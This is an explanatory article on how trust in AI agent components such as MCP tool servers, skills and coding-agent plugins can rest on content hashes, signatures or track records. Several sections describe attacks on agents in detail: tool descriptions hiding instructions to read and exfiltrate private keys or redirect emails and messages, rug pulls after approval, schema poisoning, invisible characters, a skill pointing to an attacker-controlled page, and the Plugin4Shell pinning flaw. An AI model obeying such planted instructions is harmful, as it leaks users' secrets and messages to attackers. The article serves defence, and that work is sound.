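# What agent trust should attach to: content, publisher or track record

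## What an agent loads, and three reasons to trust it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by opening files, running commands, sending messages and calling other software. Much of that software comes from people the user has never met. An agent component is anything an agent loads or calls that someone else supplies, such as a tool server, a skill, a plugin or a hosted model. Users trust components for three common reasons. The first is content pinning, where somebody has reviewed the exact files and the user accepts only those files. The second is publisher signing, where a signature or an account login shows that the files came from a publisher the user knows. The third is a track record, which is a good history for the component or its publisher.

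Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm uses an agent to handle supplier invoices and installs an invoice reader made by an outside developer. The reader extracts the supplier, amount and bank account number from each PDF invoice and passes them to the agent, which prepares the payment.

The reader usually has more access than its narrow job needs. If it runs on the bookkeeper's computer, it ordinarily has the bookkeeper's own permissions, so it can open the payroll folder, read saved keys and connect to the internet. Red Hat (2026) reports that in plugins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scripts run with the user's full permissions and with no model involved, and start-up commands run in every session before the user has typed anything. The user agrees only to the install, but the installed skill can then invoke a command that calls a script that contacts a server. Even a reader locked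 out of the rest of the disk could do damage through its ordinary output, for example by swapping one bank account number for another.

### Files on the user's disk, services on someone else's machine

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol for finding and calling tools on a server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines the application on the user's side as the host, which creates one client for each server. The full conversation stays with the host, so an invoice server should receive only what the client passes to it. Servers can be local processes or remote services.

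For each tool, the server sends a tool definition, which consists of a name, a description and a schema of the inputs. The invoice reader's definition might contain the name "read_invoice", a sentence about extracting payment details, and one input, the file's location. The model chooses tools based on this text, so whoever writes the description has some influence over the model. Definitions can also carry annotations about a tool's behaviour, for example that it only reads data. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so someone still has to decide whether to trust the server. The set of tools may also change over time, and the text that the user approved would change with it.

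A local server is a program that the user downloads and the client launches. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends, but does not require, that clients run it in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network. With a remote server, the user gets only a web address. Railway's *Choose Between Local and Remote MCP Servers* lists easier updates as an advantage of remote servers, because the operator deploys once and every client gets the new version, whereas each user of a local server has to update their own copy. This is convenient for a team, but its members don't get to decide whether to take the new version.

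A skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. Agent Skills explains that an agent loads only each skill's name and description at start-up, then reads and follows the full instructions when a task matches. A plugin is an installable package that bundles skills, tool servers or other extensions. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Software requests it by name, sends it text and gets text back. The invoice reader might well call one to interpret scanned pages.

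| Component | What the user holds | Where it runs | What can change without new files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | A folder of text, perhaps with scripts | User's machine | Anything the instructions or scripts fetch from the internet |
| Local tool server | A program | User's machine | Any online service the program calls |
| Remote tool server | A web address | Operator's machines | Everything, including the tool definitions |
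| Plugin | A folder of skills and server settings | Either or both | Whatever sits behind the addresses in the settings |
| Hosted model | A model name and an access key | Provider's machines | The model and the software around it |

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and ratings

A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from data. The common function SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 256 bits. Changing one byte of the input changes the hash, and a sound hash function makes it infeasible to construct a different file with the same hash. To pin version 1.4 of the invoice reader, a reviewer reads it, computes its hash and records the value. The bookkeeper's client computes the hash again before loading the files and refuses them if the values differ. This check uses no names or keys. A hash doesn't show that a file is safe, since malware has one too.

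A hash covers only the data that went into it. If the plugin's settings contain a web address, a hash of the plugin folder covers the address, but the service at that address can change without changing the hash.

A digital signature ties the files to a key. The publisher generates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. For each release, the publisher's software computes a hash of the files and uses the private key to produce a signature from it. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the files, but cannot use it to make a new one. According to SignPath's *Code Signing*, systems usually check the signature at installation or first execution, though some repeat the check every time the program runs. According to the US standards institute NIST (2018), a valid signature proves that nobody has modified the code and identifies whoever controlled it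 at the time of signing. That could be a thief who has the private key.

A public key is only a number, so the user still has to learn whose it is. A certificate authority checks who the applicant is and signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to a named person, company or website. Operating systems and browsers come with lists of authorities to accept. A certificate expires after a set period, and the authority can revoke it earlier, for example if the owner reports that the private key was stolen. The authority vouches for the name and does not review the software.

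A rating is a recorded judgement by someone who has used the component, such as a score, a complaint or a count of failed calls. A registry collects ratings under some identifier and typically publishes a summary. Seemingly separate raters may be one party using many false identities (a Sybil attack). The identifier may also now refer to different software from what was rated.

### Agent Plugins 1.0 carries no signature

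Until August 2026, a developer who wanted to offer the invoice reader in several agent products had to package it separately for each. Agent Plugins 1.0 is an open standard meant to end that. According to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026), the company published it on August 6 with AWS, Anysphere (the maker of the Cursor editor), Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel, and Google joined as a core maintainer the same day. According to Crosley's *Agent Plugins 1.0*, Anthropic created both MCP and the skill format but is not among the maintainers, and Claude Code keeps its own plugin format.

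Under the Agent Plugins specification, a plugin is a folder with a manifest file called plugin.json. The manifest can have ten entries, of which only the plugin's name and an identifier for the version of the standard are required. The others include a version number, an author and a link to the source code. Skills and server settings each have their own fixed place, and the settings can give either a program to launch or a web address to contact.

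None of the ten entries holds a hash or a signature. Clients check only that the author's name, email and web address are strings of characters, so a stranger can write "Microsoft" there. A publisher cannot usefully add a signature entry at the top level, because clients must report and ignore entries they do not recognise. A client can define its own signature data in an area reserved for extensions, but other clients ignore that data. No rule requires a version number to always refer to the same contents. The specification confines the package's own files to the plugin folder, but these rules "do not sandbox a plugin subprocess". A server's start command may also be just the name of a program elsewhere on the machine, which a hash of the folder would not cover.

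The omission is deliberate. Kirschner (2026), writing as a core maintainer in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, leaves publisher identity, provenance and signatures to each client, along with marketplaces, installation and updates. Hou, Wang and Blount (2026), in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, defend this choice by arguing that a code editor, a command-line tool and a managed enterprise platform have different obligations to their users. Crosley objects that the same poisoned plugin can now be installed in every compatible client, while detection depends on what review each client or user does.

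Hou and colleagues have a good argument against a compulsory trust policy, but it is weaker against an optional, standard place for a signature, which each client could check or ignore. Publishers who want signing currently add it outside the format. For Apache Magpie, an agent plugin from the Apache Software Foundation, the canonical version is a signed source release on the foundation's own server, and the marketplace entries are a convenience. Microsoft's *Agent Marketplace* is a separate toolkit that checks a SHA-256 hash and a signature at installation. The bookkeeper's protection therefore depends on which client the firm uses.

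### What each basis establishes

A matching hash shows that these are the bytes somebody reviewed. A valid signature shows that the holder of this key released them. A good track record shows that whatever has used this name has behaved well so far, or at least that nobody has noticed it misbehaving. None of these shows what will happen on the next run. Anthropic's plugin directory has a notice, reproduced by Claude Directory, that the company cannot verify that plugins "will work as intended or that they won't change".

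The bookkeeper has to add an assumption to get from any of the three to "safe to run on today's invoices". With content pinning, the bookkeeper assumes that the reviewer would have spotted any harm and that the bytes determine the software's behaviour. The second assumption is doubtful for software that feeds strangers' documents to a model, because an invoice with instructions hidden in white text can make unchanged software do something new. With publisher signing, the bookkeeper assumes that no one but the publisher has the key, and that the publisher is honest and competent.

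Trusting a track record means assuming that the future will resemble the past. Suppose the invoice reader fails at random on 1% of invoices. The chance of 300 clean runs in a row is then 0.99^300, or about 5%. So after 300 clean runs, the bookkeeper can say with roughly 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. But this calculation assumes that the same software ran every time and that the runs were independent. A developer who plans to divert one large payment can have the software process 300 or even 30,000 invoices correctly until that payment arrives.

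A track record also has to be filed under some identifier. If the firm files those 300 runs under the hash of version 1.4, the record is precise, but version 1.5 starts from nothing even if it only corrects a typo. Filing them under the publisher's key lets version 1.5 inherit the whole record, but so does any version signed with a stolen key. (Windows has used both methods, judging downloads by the file or by the signing certificate.) A bare product name is worse than either, because names can pass to new owners. The three bases are therefore not fully separate, since a track record takes on the weaknesses of its identifier.

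### Thompson's compiler

Content pinning depends on the review behind it, and a reviewer who reads source code can miss a fault that is not in the source. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how to make such a fault in his 1983 Turing Award lecture, published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His example used the C compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into the binary that a computer runs.

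Thompson first altered the compiler to recognise the source of the Unix login program and build in a back door, an extra password that would open any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have found this quickly, so Thompson added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations into the result. The attacker compiles this version once, installs the binary as the official compiler and deletes both alterations from the source. From then on, the installed compiler produces bugged versions of both itself and the login program from clean source, "with no trace in source anywhere".

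Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user from untrusted code, and suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. But his example doesn't quite support publisher signing. The login program's developers could be entirely honest, and their signature on the bugged binary would be valid. A provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a package, would be accurate but would not help. Pinning would work as designed and preserve the back door. The bookkeeper would have to trust everyone whose tools had handled the software along the way.

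The attack can be countered. A commenter on an annotated copy of Thompson's text mentions describing a countermeasure in a PhD dissertation, which is basically to rebuild the suspect compiler from its source with the help of an unrelated compiler and compare the results. Coffee (2004), in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, took a different lesson from the lecture, that important systems need independent limits on what they can do, however trustworthy they look. That would mean denying the invoice reader access to the payroll folder, no matter who signed the reader.

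A skill may be no easier to check than compiled software, even though there is no compiler between the text a reviewer reads and the text the agent loads. Red Hat points out that a careful 200-line skill with three lines that send data to an outsider reads like a good skill, and that code analysis tools have nothing to analyse because the harmful part is ordinary prose. The reviewer also sees the words but not what a model will do with them, which is a gap loosely like the one Thompson exploited. Another model may respond differently to the same words.

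### Three tests

A basis of trust is easy to satisfy while nothing changes. The cases in the following sections differ mainly in how they handle three kinds of change.

One test is an ordinary update. The developer of the invoice reader releases version 1.5, in good faith, to handle a new tax form. Content pinning keeps the firm on 1.4 until somebody reviews 1.5, which also delays any security fixes. Publisher signing accepts 1.5 immediately. A basis can fail this test by admitting a bad change or by keeping out a needed one. With a remote server, there may be no visible update to judge. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), an approved server can often change its capabilities or its access to data without new approval, and users often do not learn of it. A harmful change made after approval is called a rug pull.

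Another is a compromised maintainer, where a thief takes over the developer's account or signing key, or the developer turns hostile. The harmful release arrives through the normal channel with the usual marks of authenticity. The outcome depends on whether anything stops the release before it runs. If nothing does, it depends on how soon somebody notices and whether a revocation (notice that users must no longer trust the key, certificate or release) reaches the machines that already have the release.

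The last is gradual drift, in which behaviour changes while the name, and often the version number, stays the same. The provider might retrain the hosted model behind the invoice reader, which then begins to misread handwritten sevens. Or the developer might ship forty small updates, each reasonable, after which the reader uploads whole invoices instead of just totals. Nobody has to intend harm. In NSA's description, a server makes continual small improvements in the background, and a service that was benign when the user approved it later gains access to sensitive resources without any review. A basis of trust passes this test only if someone compares today's behaviour with what the user first approved, rather than with last week's behaviour.

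## Hashing tool definitions in the Model Context Protocol

A client can hash the text of the tool definitions that a remote server sends, even though the server leaves no files on the user's disk. The client stores the hash when the user approves the server and checks later copies of the text against it. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) recommended this because a server can change the text after the user has approved it.

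### Changing a description after approval

Invariant Labs, a company that builds security tools for agents, started from a simpler attack called tool poisoning, in which a server hides instructions to the model inside a tool's description. The company's example tool adds two numbers, but its description also contains instructions to read the user's private login key and a settings file that often holds passwords for other tool servers, and to send both in an extra input called "sidenote". When the company connected the tool to the Cursor editor, the agent read the files and sent them. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog hid the part of the input that contained the key.

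In a second experiment, the description of a similar addition tool contained an instruction to send all emails to the attacker's address. The agent followed it even though the email tool came from a separate, trusted server. The attack works without the attacker's tool running, because the tool's description is already in the model's context.

A careful user might spot such text at installation. A rug pull avoids that check because the server sends a harmless description first and the poisoned one after approval. Neither Cursor experiment included this switch, but the company later staged one against WhatsApp. A tool that offered a random fact of the day changed its description after approval, and the new description contained instructions for the model to redirect the user's messages and chat history to another number.

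PolicyLayer, a vendor of controls for MCP, looked for a named victim of an MCP rug pull in production and had found none by April 2026. A successful rug pull could easily go unnoticed, so this is only weak evidence that the attack is rare.

*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) traces the weakness to MCP attaching the user's consent to a tool's name, which lets a server keep the name and replace everything else. Phones handle this better by asking for consent again when an app's update declares new capabilities.

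### The revision of July 2026 added no integrity check

The protocol had a major revision on July 28, 2026, but the changelog lists no hash, signature or other integrity mechanism for tool definitions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Some of the changes help clients that do their own hashing. Servers should now return their tools in a fixed order, and the list no longer varies between connections. Clients can also subscribe to notices that the list has changed, although a hostile server can withhold them.

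The proposal SEP-1766 would require every server to publish a SHA-256 hash for each tool. It was still open in May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design record for a product that manages MCP servers. In late November, Model Context Protocol's index of proposals showed no hashing or pinning proposal as accepted or final. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), one person's draft, proposed adding integrity checks in a layer around the protocol.

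Even if servers published hashes, clients would still have to remember the old ones, because a server that changes a description can publish a new hash with it. Any new mechanism would also take a long time to spread. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, probed 1,000 registered servers in November 2026. Of the 549 whose protocol could be identified, 400 showed only the older one. Client-side pinning avoids this delay because it needs only the ordinary list of tools from the server.

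### Pinning step by step

1. The client fetches the tool definitions from the server.
2. It rewrites each definition in a canonical form, which is one fixed way of writing the same content.
3. It computes a hash of each rewritten definition.
4. It shows the definitions to the user and, on approval, stores the hashes together with the full text.
5. Each time it connects or fetches the list again, it repeats the calculation and compares the results with the stored hashes.
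6. If a hash differs, the client withholds that tool from the model, shows the user the old and new text, and asks again.

The canonical form matters because two definitions can mean the same thing but differ in their bytes. For example, a server might list the description before the name one day and after it the next. If the client sorts the entries alphabetically before hashing, the hash stays the same. Both hashes must follow exactly the same rules. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared stored hashes with current text and at first counted 781 descriptions as changed, but 34 were false alarms because the original program had stripped the surrounding spaces before hashing and the new check had not.

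Tidying a tool definition too much before hashing it can hide an attack. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal project built on the July 2026 revision, jkelly-dev1 tested 20 ways of computing the hash on eight hostile changes and three harmless ones. Sorting the entries removed false alarms and missed no additional attacks. Collapsing spaces and deleting invisible characters removed one more false alarm, but missed an attack that used invisible characters to make the description display in a different order from the one the model reads.

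The client should store the hashes under the server's web address or, for a local server, the command that launches it. Servers also report their own names, but nobody verifies them. In one of jkelly-dev1's tests, a second server copied an approved server's name and definition exactly. The hash matched, so a client that stored hashes by name applied the user's approval of the original to the second server.

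The timing of step 5 depends partly on the server, which, under the July 2026 revision, specifies how long the client may reuse each list of tools. jkelly-dev1 simulated a server that set this period to five minutes and then changed a definition. A client that reused the list for the whole period took the full five minutes to notice the change, while one that fetched the list before every call noticed at the next call. The software kit used in the test accepts periods of up to 24 hours. The delay is less serious for poisoned text, because the new description can't reach the model until the client fetches it. The greater risk is that the server's behaviour has also changed, and the client hasn't yet received the definition that would have revealed this.

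### Which fields the hash must cover

Suppose the bookkeeper approves this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "read_invoice",
  "description": "Extracts supplier, amount and bank account from a PDF invoice.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "file": { "type": "string", "description": "Location of the invoice" }
    }
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
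```

An approval dialog typically shows a tool's name and description, so these are the obvious fields to hash. The table compares hashing only these two fields with hashing the whole definition, sorting the entries in both cases.

| What changes on the server | Hash of name and description | Hash of the whole definition |
|---|---|---|
| The description now tells the model to read the payroll folder first | Changes | Changes |
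| A new input, "notes", has its own description asking for saved passwords | Same | Changes |
| A tool that deletes files now carries the "read-only" annotation | Same | Changes |
| The same entries arrive in another order | Same | Same |
| The schema points to a web page, and the text of that page changes | Same | Same |
| The code starts to swap bank account numbers | Same | Same |

The "notes" attack works because the model also reads the descriptions of a tool's individual inputs. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) calls this variant full schema poisoning. Some tools make the opposite mistake and hash the schema without the tool's own description. The documentation for ai-tool-guard's *MCP* module, for example, lists only the tool's name and schema as parts of its fingerprint, so Invariant Labs' original rug pull would go undetected.

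In jkelly-dev1's trial, hashing the name and description after heavy tidying caught one of the eight attacks, and hashing the whole definition as received caught seven. Neither method caught the eighth, which changed a schema stored at another web address. A client can refuse definitions that refer to outside schemas, or fetch those schemas and hash them too. Optional fields are common enough to matter. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports that 325 of 1,856 real tools had annotations and 234 had output schemas.

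The effect of these extra fields on a model is less clear. jkelly-dev1 made 120 test calls to two models, and most of the changes outside the description had no measurable effect on either. The exception was a schema that accepted undeclared inputs and had a new input pointing to an outside web address. Claude Opus 5 refused to proceed in all six trials. GPT-5.6 Terra called the tool in all six and passed an input that the approved schema didn't contain, though it never filled in the outside address. Six trials of one task are too few to rank the models, but they suggest that a client shouldn't count on the model to refuse.

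Some changes to a tool definition never reach the model. The July 2026 revision lets a server mark an input so that the client copies its value into the header of the web request, where intermediate machines can read it. If the server adds that mark to an input for a password, neither the bookkeeper nor the model sees any difference, but the hash of the whole definition changes.

Suppose the invoice server adds a second tool, "check_supplier". The hash of "read_invoice" still matches, and the new tool has no stored hash to compare with, so a client that looks only for mismatches would let it through. The client should instead treat the new tool as unapproved and withhold its description from the model until the bookkeeper approves it, because in the email experiment a description alone was enough to redirect messages.

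The client could avoid this gap with a single hash over the whole list, but then any addition would make it question every tool. The retail analytics company EDITED publishes such a hash for its server. According to EDITED's *Versioning & breaking changes*, the hash can change because of a tool the customer has no permission to call. Separate hashes plus a list of approved names are more useful to the bookkeeper, who can then see which tool changed and keep using the others.

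### Trust on first use

At the first connection, the client has nothing to compare the server's tool definitions with, so it accepts whatever the server sends and treats that as the reference from then on. This is called trust on first use. SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers, commonly works this way. It stores a machine's key at the first login and warns the user if the key later changes.

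Hashing can't detect a tool description that was already poisoned when the client first pinned it. Invariant Labs' adding tool was poisoned from the start, so its hash would have matched at every later check. The only defence at first use is the user's review, which may miss the poisoning. Dialogs often shorten descriptions, and *MCPThreatHive* notes that attackers can hide instructions in characters that human reviewers can't see.

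Each client in a firm also has its own first use. If the server changes its description on Tuesday, the bookkeeper's client raises an alarm, but if a colleague installs the same server on Wednesday, the colleague's client pins the new text without any warning. The firm can prevent this by keeping one shared list of approved hashes. MCP Hangar's developers considered pinning each tool automatically on first sight, rejected it as a security risk, and chose to have an administrator approve each hash. The administrator has more time and skill for this than the bookkeeper, but can still miss hidden instructions.

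### How often servers change

Pinning would cause little disruption if honest servers rarely changed their definitions. Three studies from 2026 are relevant, but none reports how often remote servers' live definitions change.

Bharti reconstructed 120 snapshots of the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers, from April 30 to July 28, 2026. Over that period the registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers. For each server in each snapshot, Bharti hashed the whole registry entry and, separately, its description. This description is a blurb about the server of at most 100 characters, and is separate from the tool descriptions that a model reads.

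Among servers with enough observations to judge, 75.2% never changed, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. About 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, but only 3.3% of descriptions did. On a typical day 1.465% of entries changed. Compounding that rate over 30 days gives 1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30, or 35.8%, which is three times too high because it treats changes as spread across all servers, when the same busy servers changed repeatedly.

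Bharti tested whether an auditor could focus on servers that had changed before, by ranking servers on their past changes and rechecking the top 5%. This caught only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions later changed, and about 10% once newly arrived servers were included. Past changes did help to predict future ones, but only 5% of servers had a description change on record, so the ranking gave little information about the rest.

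Bharti instead recommends content binding, which ties each audit result to a hash of the audited text and repeats the audit when the hash changes. Periodic sweeps of the whole registry would cover new arrivals and anything else that was missed. Content binding would have required about 39 new audits a day in the last month of the study, and a weekly sweep would add about 2,700 a day. On Bharti's own scanner, 747 of 18,543 live verdicts referred to descriptions that were no longer published. About half of these were already out of date when the scanner issued them, because it had been reading an old copy of the registry. The policy is meant for registry auditors, but a pinning client makes the same hash comparison.

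Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, used an August 2026 snapshot of the same registry to compare successive versions of each server. The comparison covered 37,160 transitions between versions, from 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Kraishan classed a change as additive if it offered something new alongside the old, breaking if it withdrew a package or web address, and silent if it kept every identifier but altered the meaning or destination. About 21% of the servers had at least one additive change, 16% a breaking one and 41% a silent one. Overall, 51% changed in some way.

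Kraishan counted every rewritten description as a silent change, so a corrected typo counts the same as a server's move to another host. The more worrying changes were rarer. Under the same registry name, 370 servers, or 4.2%, had switched their remote address to a different host, and Kraishan assumes that most of these were routine moves. The 51% is also closer to Bharti's results than it looks, because it leaves out servers with only one version. Servers that changed make up 21% of all 21,643 in the registry, compared with about a quarter in Bharti's panel, though the two studies covered different periods and counted changes differently.

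The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so both studies missed the text that a rug pull would alter. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the tools themselves, using 9,273 past versions of 515 servers from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. The most common changes were rewritten tool descriptions and new tools. These figures cover each server's whole history, however long, so they can't be turned into a monthly rate. The study also tested 1,869 remote servers every week for twelve weeks, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. Operators of remote servers leaned more towards adjusting single inputs, for example by rewording an input's description or adding an optional input, but the study reports only the mix of these changes, not how often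 they happened.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether well-meant changes affect agents. They had a model make realistic updates to 123 servers and gave other models the same tasks before and after the updates. After five rounds of updates, GPT-5.4's task completion score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 out of 10. In one task, a reworded input description led the agent to look up train tickets for only two stations, when it had previously found all the trains between two cities. A changed definition can therefore deserve review even without an attacker.

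### Honest rewordings and alarm fatigue

The hash of a tool definition changes completely whether a developer fixes a comma or an attacker adds an instruction to steal passwords. Wording is one of the things honest developers change most, but the client can't safely accept wording changes without review, because the attacker changes the wording too.

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm uses 20 servers with ten tools each, and 2% of the tools change each month. The 2% is invented, because the three studies give no rate for live definitions. The firm would then see four alarms a month, or 48 a year, and probably all of them would be harmless. Kraishan's scanner found no openly poisoned tool descriptions in the code of 14,353 servers, although it would have missed well-disguised ones. After a few dozen harmless alarms, the bookkeeper is likely to click "approve" without reading, even when the change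 is a real attack. None of the three studies observed users, so it is unknown how quickly this happens with MCP prompts.

The pressure to approve is greater with remote servers because the firm usually can't stay on the old version. The bookkeeper must accept the new definition or do without the tool, perhaps with invoices due that afternoon.

A client that has kept the full text can make its prompts more helpful by showing the one sentence that changed instead of a warning that two hashes differ. MCP Hangar's design sends each new hash to an administrator, so one person can review a change once for the whole firm. The organisation can choose whether a mismatch is only recorded, triggers a warning or blocks the tool. The first two settings cause fewer interruptions, but they let the changed description reach the model before anyone has reviewed it.

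Repeated approval also makes pinning less effective against gradual drift. Each approval replaces the reference, so the client compares the fortieth small update only with the thirty-ninth. The user may never have agreed to the total change. A client could address this by also keeping the first approved definition and showing how the current one differs from it.

### The code behind the definition

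A hash of the definition covers only the server's description of itself. The invoice server could leave the definition of "read_invoice" unchanged but start returning a thief's bank account number, and the client would still report a match. Wang and colleagues note that an operator can replace the software behind an unchanged web address, and a thief who has taken over the operator's account can do the same. Pinning catches the thief only if the attack requires changing the definition. If a tool's answers change while its version and definition stay the same, other kinds of evidence are needed to detect it.

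With a local server, the client can also hash the program, much as some coding agents pin plugins to a reviewed commit. This hash doesn't cover code the program downloads when it runs. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, gives the example of a server that loads its main code from an outside host. An attacker who breaks into that host can replace the code after approval, and the hashes of the installed program and its tool definitions will still match.

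## Coding-agent plugins pinned to a reviewed commit

Coding agents install plugins from marketplaces, which are catalogue files with an entry for each plugin. The entry usually gives the address of a Git repository that holds the plugin's files. Git, the standard program for recording the history of source code, saves each state of the files as a commit and identifies it by a hash. A reviewer reads the plugin at one commit and writes that commit's hash into the catalogue. Every agent that installs the plugin after that should get exactly the files the reviewer read, even if the developer, or someone who stole the developer's password, later adds something else to the repository.

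Pinning a plugin to a reviewed commit covers the program as well as its description, so it protects against more than a hash of the tool definition does. One careful review can also serve thousands of users who couldn't read the code themselves.

### What a commit hash covers

Git computes a hash for each file, then a hash for each folder from the hashes of its contents. The commit record contains the top folder's hash, the previous commit's hash, a message, and the author's name and date. Git hashes this record to get the commit hash, which therefore depends on every file.

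Branches and tags are labels that point to commits. A branch moves forward with each new commit. A tag such as "v1.4" normally stays on one commit, but anyone who controls the repository can move it. A marketplace that recorded "v1.4" instead of the commit hash would be trusting the publisher not to move the tag.

A commit hash doesn't show who wrote the code, because Git accepts any author name. GitHub advises users to check that a commit comes from the official repository rather than a fork, a copy that someone else can change.

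The usual commit hash is 160 bits long, written as 40 hexadecimal characters. Git computes it with SHA-1, an older and weaker function than SHA-256. In 2017 researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. They needed about 2^63 hash computations, while brute force would have taken about 2^80. In 2020 Leurent and Peyrin demonstrated a more flexible attack, in which the attacker picks two different beginnings and adds data to each until the hashes match.

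In both attacks, the attacker constructs both files. Matching the hash of a file that someone else has already written is much harder, and neither result made it practical. An attacker who takes over an honest developer's repository therefore can't use these methods to replace a commit that a reviewer has already approved. A dishonest developer could in principle prepare a harmless and a harmful version together and submit the harmless one for review, but both would have to be valid Git data, as GitHub notes. Since 2017, Git has also by default used a form of SHA-1 that detects and rejects data made with the known collision techniques. Collisions are a good reason to move to SHA-256, but attackers have had easier ways around a commit pin.

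### Plugin4Shell

The security company AIR published one of them on September 17, 2026. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw in four coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. All four requested the pinned commit but didn't check that they had received it. A safe installation has five steps:

1. The agent reads the repository's address and the pinned hash from the catalogue.
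2. It downloads the repository.
3. It asks Git to place the pinned commit in the plugin's folder.
4. It asks Git for the hash of the commit now in the folder, and stops if this differs from the pin.
5. It loads the plugin.

The agents left out step 4. Step 3 is only a request, and someone who controlled the repository could make Git return different code. The agent would then load that code and report a clean installation at the pinned commit. Adding the comparison fixes this, and Constantin (2026) says in *Plugin4Shell* that it takes one line.

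To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs control of the plugin's repository. The attacker could be a developer who has turned hostile, someone who stole the maintainer's account, or a new owner of the repository. The pin is meant to protect against these attackers. When the maintainer is honest, the agent receives the pinned commit whether or not it checks, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the missing check.

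AIR calls the attack "zero-click", meaning the victim does nothing. Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, adds that automatic updates must be on. The victim must also have already installed the plugin.

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told the four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on September 27.

| Agent | Fixed version | Vendor's response |
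|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released June 16 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on June 17, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI's changelog lists the new check, and AIR verified it on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | None found by September 27 | The changelog has no entry about checking the commit |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google confirmed on August 4 that it is retiring the program and will not patch it |

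AIR benefits from publicity about the flaw because it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, neither of which it says was affected. But OpenAI's changelog entry, "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts", supports AIR's account of the flaw. By September 18, none of the vendors had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number, the identifier that companies commonly use to track known flaws. A firm relying on a scanner that matches software to CVE numbers would probably have received no warning about an old version of Claude Code.

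A marketplace can't fix this on its own, because the agent resolves the pinned commit to files. AIR notes that a marketplace could reduce the risk by accepting repositories only from certain hosting sites. That would exclude sites the agents officially support, and it wouldn't protect Gemini CLI, where the flaw took a slightly different form. The bookkeeper's firm has to update the agent or stop using plugins from repositories the firm doesn't control.

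### The landing-page skill

In June 2026 AIR had tested a different weakness with its own landing-page skill. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the company published the skill through a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. The skill contained no malicious code, but its instructions directed the agent to an outside web page that AIR controlled. Every scanner AIR tried, including ones from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill as safe. AIR could then rewrite the page without changing the skill.

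AIR, which sells products for vetting skills, says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It later said it had "seized control" of the agents, although the test only collected users' email addresses. The method matters more than the number of installations, since it would work just as well on a small scale.

Step 4 of a safe installation would not have helped here, because the agent had the same files that the scanners had checked. A hash of the skill would have covered the page's address but not its contents. The reviewer could have read the page on the day of the review, but not what AIR would put there a week later.

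A marketplace can require developers to copy outside text into the plugin's folder, where the commit hash covers it. If the text has to stay elsewhere, the plugin can store a hash of it and refuse anything that doesn't match. Neither method suits an invoice reader that needs today's exchange rates, because the rates are supposed to change. The firm can instead allow the invoice reader to contact only the exchange-rate service and have it treat the reply as numbers, never as instructions. An ordinary program can do this quite reliably, but it is harder with a skill because the same model reads both the skill's instructions and the page they point to.

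### How pinned users fared in the tj-actions compromise

The best evidence for commit pins comes from an attack on ordinary software in March 2025. GitHub Actions is a service that builds and tests projects automatically. A project describes the job in a workflow file, which can call ready-made steps, known as actions, that other people maintain. The workflow can refer to an action by a version tag or by a commit hash. More than 23,000 repositories used an action called tj-actions/changed-files, which lists the files that a change affects.

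Sharma (2025), in *Harden-Runner detection*, reports that the attacker obtained an access token for a bot account that the maintainer used, then created a malicious commit and moved the action's existing version tags to it. Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, reports that the attack started at 16:57 UTC on March 14 and affected 361 tags. A workflow that used v1.0.0 now ran the attacker's new code. The code copied secrets such as passwords and access keys into the job's log, which anyone can read if the repository is public. GitHub removed the action about 21 hours later.

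Workflows pinned to a full commit hash kept running the old code. Cohen and Troper report in *15 Hours of Open-Sourced Hell* that these users were unaffected unless they updated to the malicious commit while it was available. Cohen and Troper work for a security vendor, but their conclusion also follows from how Git works, because moving a tag doesn't change the files that a commit hash identifies.

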